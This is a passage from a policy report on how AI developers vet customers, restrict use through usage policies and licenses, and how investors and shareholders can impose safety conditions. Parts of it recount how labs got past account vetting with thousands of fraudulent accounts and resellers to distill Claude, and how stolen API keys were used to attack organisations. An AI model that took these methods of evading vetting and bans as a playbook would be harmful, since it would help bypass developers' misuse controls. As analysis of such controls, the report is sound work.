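Both developers can verify fairly well that an applicant exists, and Anthropic can also use the evidence it requires to check whether a testing firm has a record in the field. They have to rely much more on the applicant's word about how it will use the model. Logs help only partly, because a log might show Claude probing a hospital's network but not whether the hospital had agreed to the test.

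OpenAI's biology program also relies heavily on applicants' promises. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for a verifiable identity, an institutional affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The applicant warrants that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff and a named person who oversees access. It must report any misuse within 24 hours. An outsider would need to visit or audit the institution to check whether those controls work.

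Checks on an organization also reveal little about its individual members. When OpenAI introduced organization verification, the analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) that it verified organizations, not individual users. The newer programs narrow this gap by capping the number of users and granting access to named staff, but the customer still largely chooses who those people are.

### Ownership and location

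OpenAI supports its API only in listed countries and territories, and warns that it may block or suspend anyone who uses the service or offers access to it elsewhere. A location rule alone does not cover a company in a permitted country whose parent company is in a forbidden one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that, for national security reasons, the company offers no commercial access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

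To apply such a rule, a developer needs to know who ultimately controls each customer. Egan and Heim's scheme for cloud hosts includes owners among the required details, but OpenAI's organization verification and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program don't list them among the details applicants must prepare. The developers may still check ownership, since they can use a registration number to look up a company in a register, and OpenAI's risk screening could extend to owners. But a register may name a company's directors without naming the people who ultimately control it. Daybreak customers must report material changes to their application, but that would cover a change of owner only if the form had asked about ownership.

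In the cases Anthropic has published, it identified who was behind the accounts largely from their traffic. It compared internet addresses and technical data attached to requests, and other companies that had seen the same activity sometimes confirmed its conclusions. Data from one set of accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot, a Chinese AI lab. Analyzing traffic can expose a hidden customer, but only after the customer has used the model for some time.

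Governments can also decide who gets access. Anthropic had to suspend access to Mythos 5 because of US export controls, and restored it for a set of American organizations after the government approved. The company now reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

### False accounts and resellers

The largest known failures of customer vetting involve distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but they forbid rivals to distill them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The labs reached Claude through commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent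 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers about a campaign by operators it linked to Alibaba. Lawfare reports that they used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. That averages about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 26 a day, which an ordinary programmer could easily reach. The traffic was probably unevenly distributed, but a developer that examined accounts one at a time could well miss such a campaign. To catch it, the developer would have to notice that the accounts were coordinated, which Anthropic has built tools to detect.

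The numbers had risen again by September, when Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese labs and attributing 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* gives the same figure for Alibaba. That figure may include the exchanges reported in June, so adding the two could count some exchanges twice.

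These counts come from a company that has a commercial interest in stopping rivals and also uses the cases to argue for export controls. The three labs accused in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI made the same general charge against six companies, including those three labs, and described campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies urge developers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare what they see, because each may see only part of a campaign. They also advise developers to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, which could harm an honest customer who was suspected by mistake and never learned why its results had become worse.

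Criminals can also take over a properly vetted customer's access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes extortionists who stole a company's AI access keys from its software vendors. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Better checks on the key's owner would not have helped, but requiring keys to expire within seven days would have shortened the attack.

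Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved a Fable or Mythos model. This is encouraging for trusted access but doesn't show that the vetting worked. Fable has been open to the public since June, so its safeguards may be a large part of the reason, and few organizations had access to Mythos.

### Delay, exclusion and identity data

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. It sets no target for Specialized Access. AppSec Santa (2026), a security website, describes a faster decision, in which Claude's safeguards blocked a researcher in the morning and Anthropic approved the researcher that afternoon. An applicant who qualifies for a lower tier can use it while waiting for a higher one, and a refused applicant can reapply after seven days.

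Small firms and people who work alone have a harder time qualifying. Individuals cannot apply for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red. A small testing firm with no accreditation, CVE credit or similar credential needs at least a year in business, two certified testers and proof of recent work. A capable tester who went independent six months ago would fail the first two requirements, while established competitors could use the stronger tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced capabilities. OpenAI states that no contract or purchase guarantees access to Daybreak.

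In biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims. Such safeguards may hinder scientists in general only slightly. On a test of scientific research tasks, the public Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Safeguards would probably hinder a virologist much more, because they concentrate on that kind of work.

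Applicants also share sensitive information. An independent researcher may have to submit a passport image and a selfie, and the developer may keep prompts that describe unfixed flaws. Anthropic plans to let eligible organizations keep this data in cloud storage they control, though its automated monitoring would still examine the data. This option is not yet generally available.

Applicants can find it hard to challenge mistakes. OpenAI gives no further details about individual verification decisions and does not let staff override them, though some applicants can retry or appeal. In *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked other users what might have led the company to reject an ID that matched the account. Customers who are refused keep the access they already had.

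OpenAI argues in *Request Daybreak Access* that vetting, together with its other safeguards, reduces the risk of misuse enough to let more defenders use powerful models, though it does not expect vetting to prevent all misuse. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish how many applications it accepts or refuses, though Anthropic reports extending Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations early access to Mythos for defensive work, to about 150 new organizations in more than fifteen countries. Without the number of refusals, and some idea of how many were mistaken, outsiders cannot tell how many legitimate researchers the programs turn away.

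## What model licenses and usage policies require of deployers

Once a supplier has accepted a customer, the contract governs how the customer may use the model. A company that opens an account accepts the developer's standard terms and usage policy, while one that downloads an open-weight model gets a license, often with similar restrictions. These documents contain many prohibitions but require fewer safety practices, most of which they describe loosely.

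### Thirty policies in 2024

In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) compared the policies of 30 model developers as of April 2024. Klyman looked for use restrictions first in each developer's terms of service, then in the license of its best-known model, and then in any separate document that either of these made binding. Klyman listed every distinct forbidden use line by line, treating two phrases as the same restriction only if their wording was nearly identical, and then went through all the policies again to check the coding. This produced a list of 127 restrictions and a grid showing which developers had each one.

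The number of restrictions varied widely between policies. Anthropic's contained 69 of the 127 restrictions, OpenAI's and Cohere's 46 each, and Meta's 44. The Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models in the United Arab Emirates, had six. Developers that released their models' weights had 24.5 restrictions on average, compared with 20 for those that did not, even though releasing weights leaves a developer with much less power to enforce them. Klyman suggests that this weaker enforcement may partly explain the difference, since a developer gives up little by adding a ban it cannot enforce. Many open-weight developers also reuse standard licenses with long lists of restrictions, and the average excludes those with no policy.

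Of the 30 policies, 26 banned misinformation or disinformation, and 26 banned harassment or abuse. Only 21 named harm to children or child sexual abuse material, eight restricted medical advice and four mentioned eating disorders. Some of these gaps matter less because all 30 policies also banned illegal content, which covers child sexual abuse material even when a policy doesn't name it. Gaps matter more for content that is generally legal, such as advice on extreme dieting.

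Klyman also measured how far each pair of policies agreed:

agreement = (restrictions in both + restrictions in neither) ÷ 127

This measure makes short policies look alike. The policy of Together, another open-weight developer, had seven restrictions, so even if it had shared none with the Falcon policy's six, the two would have agreed on the 114 of 127 restrictions that neither contained, or 90%. Low scores are more informative. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered models from seven developers, and Anthropic's policy scored below 0.6 against each of the other six, so it differed from each on at least 51 restrictions. To enforce every developer's policy, a cloud host would have needed substantially different rules for different models, and Klyman found little evidence that hosts had built the tools to do this.

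Developers can change their policies at any time. In January 2024, OpenAI reportedly removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses. Anthropic was then one of nine developers that banned political content such as campaigning and lobbying, but its current policy focuses on deception and interference in politics. The policy now also bans promoting eating disorders. Public policies do not always apply to every customer. Klyman notes that large customers may negotiate private terms, and Anthropic says it may tailor its restrictions for some government customers.

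### The practices that suppliers require

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now contains several required practices as well as bans. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Among cloud hosts, AWS's Responsible AI Policy (2025) covers its own models and those it offers from other developers. Microsoft's *Code of Conduct* covers Microsoft's AI services, and its older *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* lists more safeguards. For open-weight models, Meta's 2023 policy for Llama 2 is a useful comparison, and *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) quotes many of its terms.

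| Practice | Supplier | What the deployer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of AI | Anthropic | Tell outside users of a chatbot or agent that it is AI, at least at the start of each session or in the interface |
| Human review | Anthropic | Have a qualified person review advice and decisions in eleven areas before anyone receives or acts on them |
| Human review | Microsoft | Provide "appropriate human oversight" where an application may have serious consequences for someone |
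| Age protection | Anthropic | Follow a separate set of guidelines, and the law, if the product serves minors |
| Age protection | Meta, Llama 2 | Use age checks where the law requires them for material such as obscenity |
| Testing | Microsoft, older code | Test the application thoroughly, "as appropriate" |
| Incident reporting | Anthropic | Promptly report a compromised account or an attack on it |
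| Control of machines | Anthropic | Have a qualified person able to stop dangerous equipment at any time, with safety limits that do not depend on the model |

The disclosure rule is the easiest to check, because Anthropic could open the start-up's app and look for the notice. The rule does not set a size for the notice or require the start-up to name Claude or Anthropic.

Anthropic defines human review in much more detail than the other suppliers. The reviewer needs training or experience in the field, a license where the law requires one, and authority to change the result. They must also "meaningfully review" the result before the deployer passes it on. The requirement covers eleven areas, including law, medicine, credit, housing and employment. General information is exempt, as are some decisions wholly in a person's favor, such as paying an insurance claim.

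The medical category includes assessing or treating a mental health condition, so it can apply to the companion chatbot. A character in the app may explain how stress affects sleep, but before it tells a user that she has depression and should raise her dose of medication, a qualified person must review the advice. Nobody can do that during a live conversation, so in practice the start-up has to prevent the character from giving such advice. It can't rely on the model to refuse, since Henderson and Lemley report that models answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice even where their developers' terms restricted such answers.

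The wording has become more exact over time. An earlier Anthropic policy required "a qualified professional in that field" to review content for consumers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* of 2025 clarified that the company's high-risk requirements applied to consumer-facing uses and not to dealings between businesses. Under the current policy, the requirements apply when the model gives advice or helps make a decision about an individual, so they cover a company that uses Claude to rank its own job applicants. The more exact wording makes it easier for an honest deployer to comply, but it does not let Anthropic see whether a review took place.

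Cloud hosts' rules leave more to the deployer's judgment. AWS requires customers who use its AI services for consequential decisions to evaluate the risks and adopt safeguards, according to Best of AI's summary of the policy, *AWS Responsible AI Policy*. Microsoft's older code called for thorough testing, limits on inputs and outputs, measures to detect fraudulent users, and channels for feedback, all "as appropriate for the application and circumstances". Such loose language is reasonable because a host that serves both hospitals and game studios could hardly give them the same test plan. But a supplier would find it hard to prove that a deployer had broken such a rule unless the deployer had done nothing at all.

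Rules on protecting minors can be vague. Anthropic's policy applies its extra guidelines to "products serving minors", including those that let minors interact directly with its models. This could mean any app that minors can get into, or only apps meant for them. A start-up that relies on users ticking a box to confirm that they are adults would prefer the narrower reading. OpenAI's January 2025 policy had a similar weakness, because it forbade tools that "target" children under 13. Meta's rule for Llama 2 adds little to the age checks the law already requires.

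A ban can sometimes make up for a weak age check. Anthropic forbids erotic chats for all users, so a start-up that builds a romantic character on Claude must prevent such chats whether or not it knows the user's age.

Incident reporting is the least developed practice. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require a customer to report security problems with its account. Anthropic invites anyone to report harmful outputs, but neither document obliges the start-up to report harm to a user. OpenAI's trusted-access program for biologists requires participants to report misuse within 24 hours.

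### From the developer to the end user

Anthropic's flow-down clause works as follows.

1. The start-up accepts Anthropic's commercial terms. Under these, the "Customer and its Users" may use Claude only in compliance with the usage policy. "Users" means the start-up's own customers and end users.
2. The start-up writes its own terms for the people who use its app. Anthropic requires it to warn them that they should not rely on the model's factual statements without checking them. Its commercial terms don't expressly require the start-up to copy out the whole usage policy, but the start-up has good reason to include similar bans, because it answers for what its users do.
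3. A user accepts the start-up's terms, and perhaps never learns which model is behind the character.

Suppose this user has the chatbot write threatening messages to a former girlfriend. The usage policy forbids harassment, and Anthropic says it applies to the end users of products that contain Claude. But the user has made no agreement with Anthropic, and Henderson and Lemley argue that terms of service can bind at most the parties who deal with the AI company. The start-up could act against the user under its own terms, but Anthropic would have difficulty suing him for breach of contract. Its rights are even weaker against a stranger who copies the messages from a website, because the terms do not attach to the text.

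Anthropic therefore has contractual rights only against the start-up. It can demand information about how the start-up uses Claude and suspend the account if "any User" breaks the policy. An earlier version of the terms required customers to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that their users complied, so a start-up that had tried hard and failed could argue that it had met its obligation. The current terms give it no such defense against suspension.

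Under the financial terms, Anthropic can recover little for most breaches. Each side's liability is limited to the fees that the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and neither can claim for lost goodwill. If the start-up had paid $20,000, it would owe at most $20,000 for failing to disclose that its character was AI. If the woman who received the threats sued Anthropic, the limit would not apply, and the start-up would have to defend the claim and pay any judgment, except to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's own breach or misconduct. That obligation could deter a large company, but it would be less of a deterrent to a start-up that could not pay.

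Passing the rules down can also put responsibility on the wrong person. Klyman cites vulnerable users who turn to a model for help because they want to harm themselves. Anthropic's current policy forbids users to solicit methods of suicide, so a person in crisis who asks the chatbot for one breaks the rules. What matters then is how the start-up's product responds, and punishing the user would be pointless.

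When the start-up obtains Claude through a cloud host, it must also answer to the host. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* explains that the models on its Bedrock service may come with the seller's own license, which customers accept in addition to AWS's terms. AWS also forbids customers to "facilitate or allow others" to misuse its AI services, so the start-up is answerable to AWS for its users too. In *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS reserves the right to look for breaches of the model developers' policies as well as its own. The developer may see much less. Under Anthropic's 2024 terms for customers who used Claude through Google's cloud, Anthropic received data such as the volume of use but not the content, so it had little means of learning when to use its contractual right to enforce its policy.

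### Responsible AI Licenses

Developers of downloadable models usually attach conditions through a license distributed with the files. A Responsible AI License lets people use and share a model if they respect a list of forbidden uses. Some versions also limit use to research. OpenRAIL licenses instead let people use, change and redistribute the model for any purpose not on the list, as long as they pass on the same restrictions. This resembles "copyleft" in open-source software, where anyone who builds on a program must release the result on the original terms. Models under these licenses do not qualify as open source, however, because open-source software by definition cannot restrict how people use it.

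McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary*, counted the licenses on Hugging Face, the main website where developers share models. In September 2022, 209 model repositories had a license of this type, about 1% of the total. By January 2024 there were 41,700, or 24% of the 174,163 repositories with a license. Only the Apache license, which has no use restrictions, was more common. Another 3,566 repositories used Meta's Llama 2 license, which the researchers counted separately.

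These figures probably overstate how many developers deliberately chose a Responsible AI License. The image generator Stable Diffusion carried such a license, and many of the repositories held text-to-image models. These licenses ranked fourth by downloads. The figures also don't measure whether anyone obeyed the licenses.

McDuff and colleagues then sorted 77 clauses from the leading licenses into 22 kinds. Nearly all of the licenses banned illegal uses and the exploitation of minors. Seven of the eight licenses or license families in their comparison forbade people to publish generated content without disclosing that it was machine-generated. Six forbade fully automated decisions that create or end binding obligations. Four restricted medical advice, with exceptions such as use under professional oversight. The last three restrictions are worded as bans but in effect require a practice,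 because the deployer may go ahead only if it labels the content or involves a person. Only Llama 2's license required deployers to tell end users about the known dangers of their AI system.

Differences between licenses create practical problems. A developer who combines two models under different licenses will probably have to follow whichever restrictions are stricter. Some older software licenses may be incompatible with any restrictions on use. McDuff and colleagues also interviewed four people who had released projects under Responsible AI Licenses. One said the team lacked the expertise and resources to handle licensing. Another said people had trouble telling one modified license from another.

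The researchers therefore propose "standardized customization", a common core of restrictions with optional additions for fields such as medicine. They built a prototype license generator in which a developer ticks the restrictions it wants, and they suggest software that would scan a project's components for conflicts. These tools would make licenses easier to write and read. Several of the researchers belong to the initiative that promotes Responsible AI Licenses, and interviews with four adopters cannot show why other developers did not adopt the licenses. Still, their case for standard wording is convincing, because a deployer can more easily comply with terms it has seen before.

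Standard wording would not solve the problem of enforcing restrictions once a model is passed on. Klyman describes an objection that licensees have no duty to enforce the restrictions against the people they pass the model to, and that the original developer cannot sue those people either. If the start-up adapted a restricted model and gave it to another company, that company's license would include the restriction, but perhaps nobody with the right to enforce it would know or care about a breach.

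Klyman and McDuff et al. both expect the licenses to influence companies anyway, because corporate lawyers read them and try to avoid legal risk. That seems likely for large firms, but a two-person start-up may have no lawyer. Neither study measured compliance.

### Whether a court would enforce the terms

Henderson and Lemley doubt that many of these restrictions would survive in court. Their argument starts from how copyright licenses work. If a programmer lets people copy some code only for noncommercial purposes, a business that copies it for profit infringes the copyright, because the license doesn't cover that use. Without a copyright, there would be nothing to infringe, so the restriction would have no legal force as a license.

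Developers probably own no copyright in their models' outputs or weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. The Copyright Office requires a human author, and it treats a typical prompt like instructions to a commissioned artist, with the machine determining how they are carried out. A model's outputs therefore do not belong to its developer, and most developers disclaim ownership of them anyway. A similar argument applies to weights, because engineers choose the data and the training method but an automated process sets billions of individual values. Weights are also arguably a process or method of operation, which copyright does not protect.

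The argument about weights is less certain than the one about outputs, because a court could find enough human creativity for copyright in the many decisions engineers make while training a model. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. The applicant had named a machine as the only author of a picture, so the ruling supports Henderson and Lemley on outputs but does not settle who, if anyone, authored a model's weights.

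Even if copyright protects model weights, it would not cover every term in the license. Courts distinguish conditions, which limit the permission to copy, from other promises, which the owner can enforce only under contract law. A duty to check users' ages would probably count as one of these other promises because it has so little to do with copying.

A contract claim does not require the developer to own a copyright, but it has two limits. First, the terms do not bind someone who never agreed to them, which is a particular problem when files pass from one person to the next. Second, federal copyright law overrides, or preempts, some claims under state law. Courts in some parts of the United States will not enforce a contract that forbids copying that copyright law allows, while courts elsewhere are more willing to. Henderson and Lemley expect restrictions on competitors, whose legality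 is also disputed on other grounds, to fare worse than rules on responsible use. A promise to tell users that they are talking to AI does not restrict copying, so preemption seems a weak objection to it.

A developer's ability to enforce its terms against the companion chatbot start-up depends largely on how the start-up gets its model. If the start-up has an account with Anthropic, it has clearly made an agreement, and Anthropic can cut off access without going to court. If it downloaded the model from a third party's website, the developer cannot cut off access and may have no contract with the start-up or copyright to rely on.

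Other laws offer developers little help. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets copyright owners demand that websites remove infringing copies. Meta used it in 2023 against unofficial copies of its first Llama model, but gave up as the model spread and people began to contest the demands. Henderson and Lemley also think claims under the federal computer-hacking law or for interference with property are unlikely to succeed. As of 2025, they knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its rules on responsible use, despite clear evidence of misuse. In 2024, San Francisco's city attorney used California's unfair competition law to sue the operators of websites that used altered open models to make sexual images of people without their consent.

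Henderson and Lemley do not entirely regret this, because they dislike rules that companies create simply by posting them on a website and worry that threats of enforcement discourage honest research into models' flaws. They would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid.

A statute can also strengthen a license term. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers of certain generative AI systems to build in hidden labels that identify generated content, and to require licensees by contract to keep the labeling capability. If a developer learns that a licensee has removed it, the developer must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Because the statute imposes the duty to stop, a court could enforce it without deciding who owns the model's weights.

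## Safety conditions attached to investment

An investment agreement can require more of a deployer than a usage policy does, because an investor negotiates with one company at a time while a model developer publishes the same terms for thousands. A fund that backs the companion chatbot start-up could insist on age checks, choose who tests them, and hold back part of the money until the checks work. Few funds appear to go this far, although they could add such conditions to their existing contracts with little redrafting.

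### The instruments, in the order of a deal

A deal begins with due diligence, the investor's investigation of the company. The fund could ask the start-up for its test results, complaints from users' families, and any warnings from its model developer. Orrick's *AI, Risk, and Reps* (2026), a law firm's guide for founders, describes questions about training data, how the company runs its AI, and who owns the output. Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025) adds questions about user trust and dependence on one model supplier. The fund has the most leverage at this stage, when it can still decline to invest or lower its price if the answers are bad.

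The company then gives warranties, formal promises that certain facts about it are true. If one proves false, the company must fix the problem or pay compensation. In the standard American template, from the National Venture Capital Association, the company promises that it uses generative AI tools in line with license terms and the law. A start-up that ignored Anthropic's rule on telling users they are talking to AI might therefore owe its investor compensation as well. The British template covers all AI, and Orrick reports that it requires systems not to pose a risk or cause harm. It also requires governance policies. A company may negotiate to promise only that, as far as it is aware, it complies with AI law.

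Warranties generally describe the company on the day it signs, so they are little help if the start-up drops its age checks a month later. Compensation also comes from a company the investor now partly owns, so a fund with a fifth of the shares in effect bears a fifth of the cost. In Germany, founders usually give warranties too, which eases that problem.

Covenants are promises about future conduct, such as keeping age checks in place or commissioning yearly safety tests. A lender can often demand early repayment when a borrower breaks a covenant, but a shareholder usually has to sue or use a remedy in the agreement, such as an extra board seat. Covenants are easiest to obtain just before signing. Enforcing them is easiest just before the next funding round, when new investors ask whether the company keeps its promises.

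An investor that pays in stages does not need to sue to enforce a safety condition, because it keeps the rest of the money until the company reaches a milestone. This leverage ends with the final payment. *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Strömberg, 2003) studied 213 venture investments and found that contracts frequently made control rights and future funding depend on financial and non-financial performance. Making them depend on a safety test would be a new use of a familiar type of clause.

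Information rights give an investor the company's accounts and sometimes access to its records. They could also require the company to report serious incidents, complaints involving minors, and any suspension by a supplier. If the company withholds this information, the investor can go to court, but is more likely to complain and take the refusal into account at the next funding round. Some investors may prefer not to ask, since knowing about a danger could embarrass them later.

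A board seat lets the investor's representative question management, propose a safety review and vote on who runs the company. Management can ignore a director's advice without necessarily breaching a contract, so the director needs allies, and the seat is most powerful when investors together control the board. Directors also owe their duties to the company, which limits how far they can put the public's interests ahead of the company's.

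Vetoes let investors block listed decisions, usually a sale of the company or an issue of new shares. The list could also include opening the company's app to minors or moving to a model with weaker safeguards. A veto over changing models would help with displacement, since an investor could stop the company from switching and the model developer cannot. Vetoes are most effective before the company acts, because a court may be able to block a planned sale but cannot undo harm from a product already in use.

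### An invented example of staged funding

In a hypothetical deal, a fund agrees to invest $6 million in the companion chatbot start-up. It pays $2 million at signing and owes the other $4 million once the app passes an outside test of how it responds to users at risk of suicide.

1. The two sides choose a testing firm and write the pass mark into the contract. The start-up sets aside the testing fee from the first payment.
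2. In month five, the testers hold 300 conversations with the app in which they play users in distress. The start-up does not see the scripts in advance. Clinicians mark each conversation as safe or unsafe.
3. If no more than six conversations are unsafe, the fund must pay within ten days.
4. If seven or more are unsafe, the start-up has until month seven to fix the app and take a new test with new scripts. After a second failure, the fund may keep its $4 million.

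The pass mark allows a failure rate of 2%. An app that mishandles 1% of such conversations would pass about 97% of the time, and one that mishandles 4% would pass only about 4% of the time. An app at exactly 2% would have roughly a 60% chance of passing, so the result is weak evidence about apps with failure rates near 2%.

The start-up spends $250,000 a month, so its first $2 million lasts eight months. After the retest at the end of month seven, it has one month's money left. The founders therefore have a strong reason to fix the app, but the fund also has a reason to waive a failed test. If it refuses to pay and nobody else invests, the company fails and the fund loses its $2 million. The contract could require the fund to tell its own investors whenever it waives a failed test, but it could do little about a rival fund that offers $4 million without a test. The fund would also want a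 covenant requiring a new test after each change of model, because the start-up could alter the app once it had the money.

SoftBank set a condition of this type in 2025, when it agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. The total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete a corporate restructuring by the end of the year. OpenAI completed it in October, but the condition may not have been decisive, because other investors wanted the change too. The condition also protected investors' returns, which SoftBank already cared about.

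### What venture funds have promised

The best-known promises come from Responsible Innovation Labs, a nonprofit coalition. Hemant Taneja of the venture firm General Catalyst founded it with two former executives of the payments company Stripe, according to Fortune's *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage responsible AI use* (2023). In November 2023 the coalition published voluntary commitments for start-ups and investors, and 35 venture firms were the first to sign. The firms promised to win start-up leaders' support for responsible AI, be open about how systems work, forecast risks and benefits, test products for safety, and keep improving them.

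The commitments are not binding, and InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* reports that investors and start-ups enforce them themselves. Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* describes them as an attempt to shape company culture rather than force compliance, and partly as a way to head off government regulation. The number of signatories later passed 100, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, which expected signatories to ask start-ups for risk forecasts and testing procedures.

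Paladin Capital Group's *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security* sets out 14 commitments by 21 investors, many of them specialists in cybersecurity or defense. The investors promise, for example, to ensure that companies test AI models robustly, protect against misuse and consider human alternatives to full automation. The commitments apply only to new investments in which the signatory leads the round. They mainly guide due diligence, though investors may add contract terms or use board oversight "where appropriate". Under the principles, companies should remain free to choose their own methods. The signatories promise their best efforts "if at all possible", so it would be hard to show that one had broken a commitment.

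Neither group appears to have published a case of these promises leading an investor to refuse a deal or change its terms, or a company to alter a product. Venture deals are private, so some effects may not have been announced. But the organizers wanted more investment funds to sign, and a success story would have helped persuade them. After three years without a published example, it seems reasonable to doubt that the commitments have changed much.

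Many funds also lack the skills to apply them. Reframe Venture, a network for responsible investors, and two partner organizations surveyed 56 venture investors between September 2025 and February 2026. In Fehlinger (2026), *Pioneering VC Survey*, 73% of respondents expected companies with stronger responsible data and AI practices to do better financially. Yet only 14%, about eight people, rated their own firm's assessment of AI risks as good, and 27% thought they had enough expertise in-house, according to ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*. The industry-wide figures may well be lower, because people who answer a survey on responsible AI are probably more interested in it than most.

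Pressure could also come from limited partners, the pension funds, endowments and other institutions that invest in venture funds. About half of the venture investors surveyed expected responsible AI to come up when they next raised a fund. In an earlier study of American and European limited partners, 75% saw harm from data and AI as a significant long-term investment risk, according to *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI* (Fehlinger, 2025). However, ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI is top of mind for big institutional LPs* notes that these institutions rely on fund managers' expertise and admit they cannot evaluate it properly.

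### Investors that also supply computing power

Amazon, Google and Microsoft can withhold computing power as well as money from the AI developers they invest in. But they profit from a developer's growth through both their shares and its cloud bills, which weakens their reason to slow that growth. In a January 2025 study, US Federal Trade Commission staff reported that these companies' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic gave them various consultation, control and exclusivity rights, and required the developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud.

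Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 made more of these terms public. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) summarizes the final prospectus, the document a company must give investors when it sells shares to the public. Amazon holds 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but neither stake carries a general vote. Suppliers' contracts give them other leverage, including over when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. The terms Zinner describes concern money and equipment, not safety, and their existence does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

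AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as its chips reached delivery and deployment milestones. At the listing, it bought $2.5 billion of that stock at once. Google paid $10 billion of the $20 billion it had promised subject to conditions. By paying, the two companies gave up whatever leverage the conditions on that $12.5 billion had provided.

Microsoft and OpenAI created a safety condition under which their joint Deployment Safety Board had to approve either company's release of the most capable models. In June 2024, The New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board reviewed it. Microsoft first disputed the account and then confirmed it. Microsoft, the investor, had bypassed the check, so such an arrangement also needs someone to enforce it against the investor.

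### Shareholders of a listed AI company

Anyone can invest in a publicly traded company, but most shareholders have very little influence. Anthropic is an extreme case. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the general vote. All the ordinary shares together, including the founders' own and those sold to the public, carry the other 49.9%. That vote elects three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects the other four. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

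According to the filing, public shareholders generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a small exception, in which the founders' share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares if most of the founders cannot agree. Unequal voting rights are common in the industry, and 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

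Anthropic's shareholders have some legal rights. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. Delaware law requires such a company to report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years. If the company is listed, shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty if together they hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $88.91, Anthropic's closing price on November 20, $2 million would buy about 22,500 shares, which a pension fund could easily afford. Winning would be much harder, because the law protects informed and disinterested directors unless no sensible person would approve their decision. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) agree that the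 company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

Shareholders can also propose resolutions, such as one asking for a report on safety tests, but these are usually advisory. At Apple in 2024, a proposal for more openness about its use of AI won 37.5% of the vote and failed. At Anthropic, the founders could defeat such a proposal even if every public shareholder supported it. The proposal's backers could only hope that a large vote would embarrass the company into acting.

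Investors had more leverage before the sale, when Anthropic still wanted their money. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, urged caution in a letter to prospective investors and asked Goldman Sachs, one of the banks running the sale, to postpone it. *SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO* reports its appeal to the company over safety concerns. The sale went ahead, and Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the public offering and a private sale alongside it. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, argues that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release would remain in place after a missed revenue target. Investors can raise this at any time, but with this much cash Anthropic has little need to satisfy them.

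### Evidence from project finance

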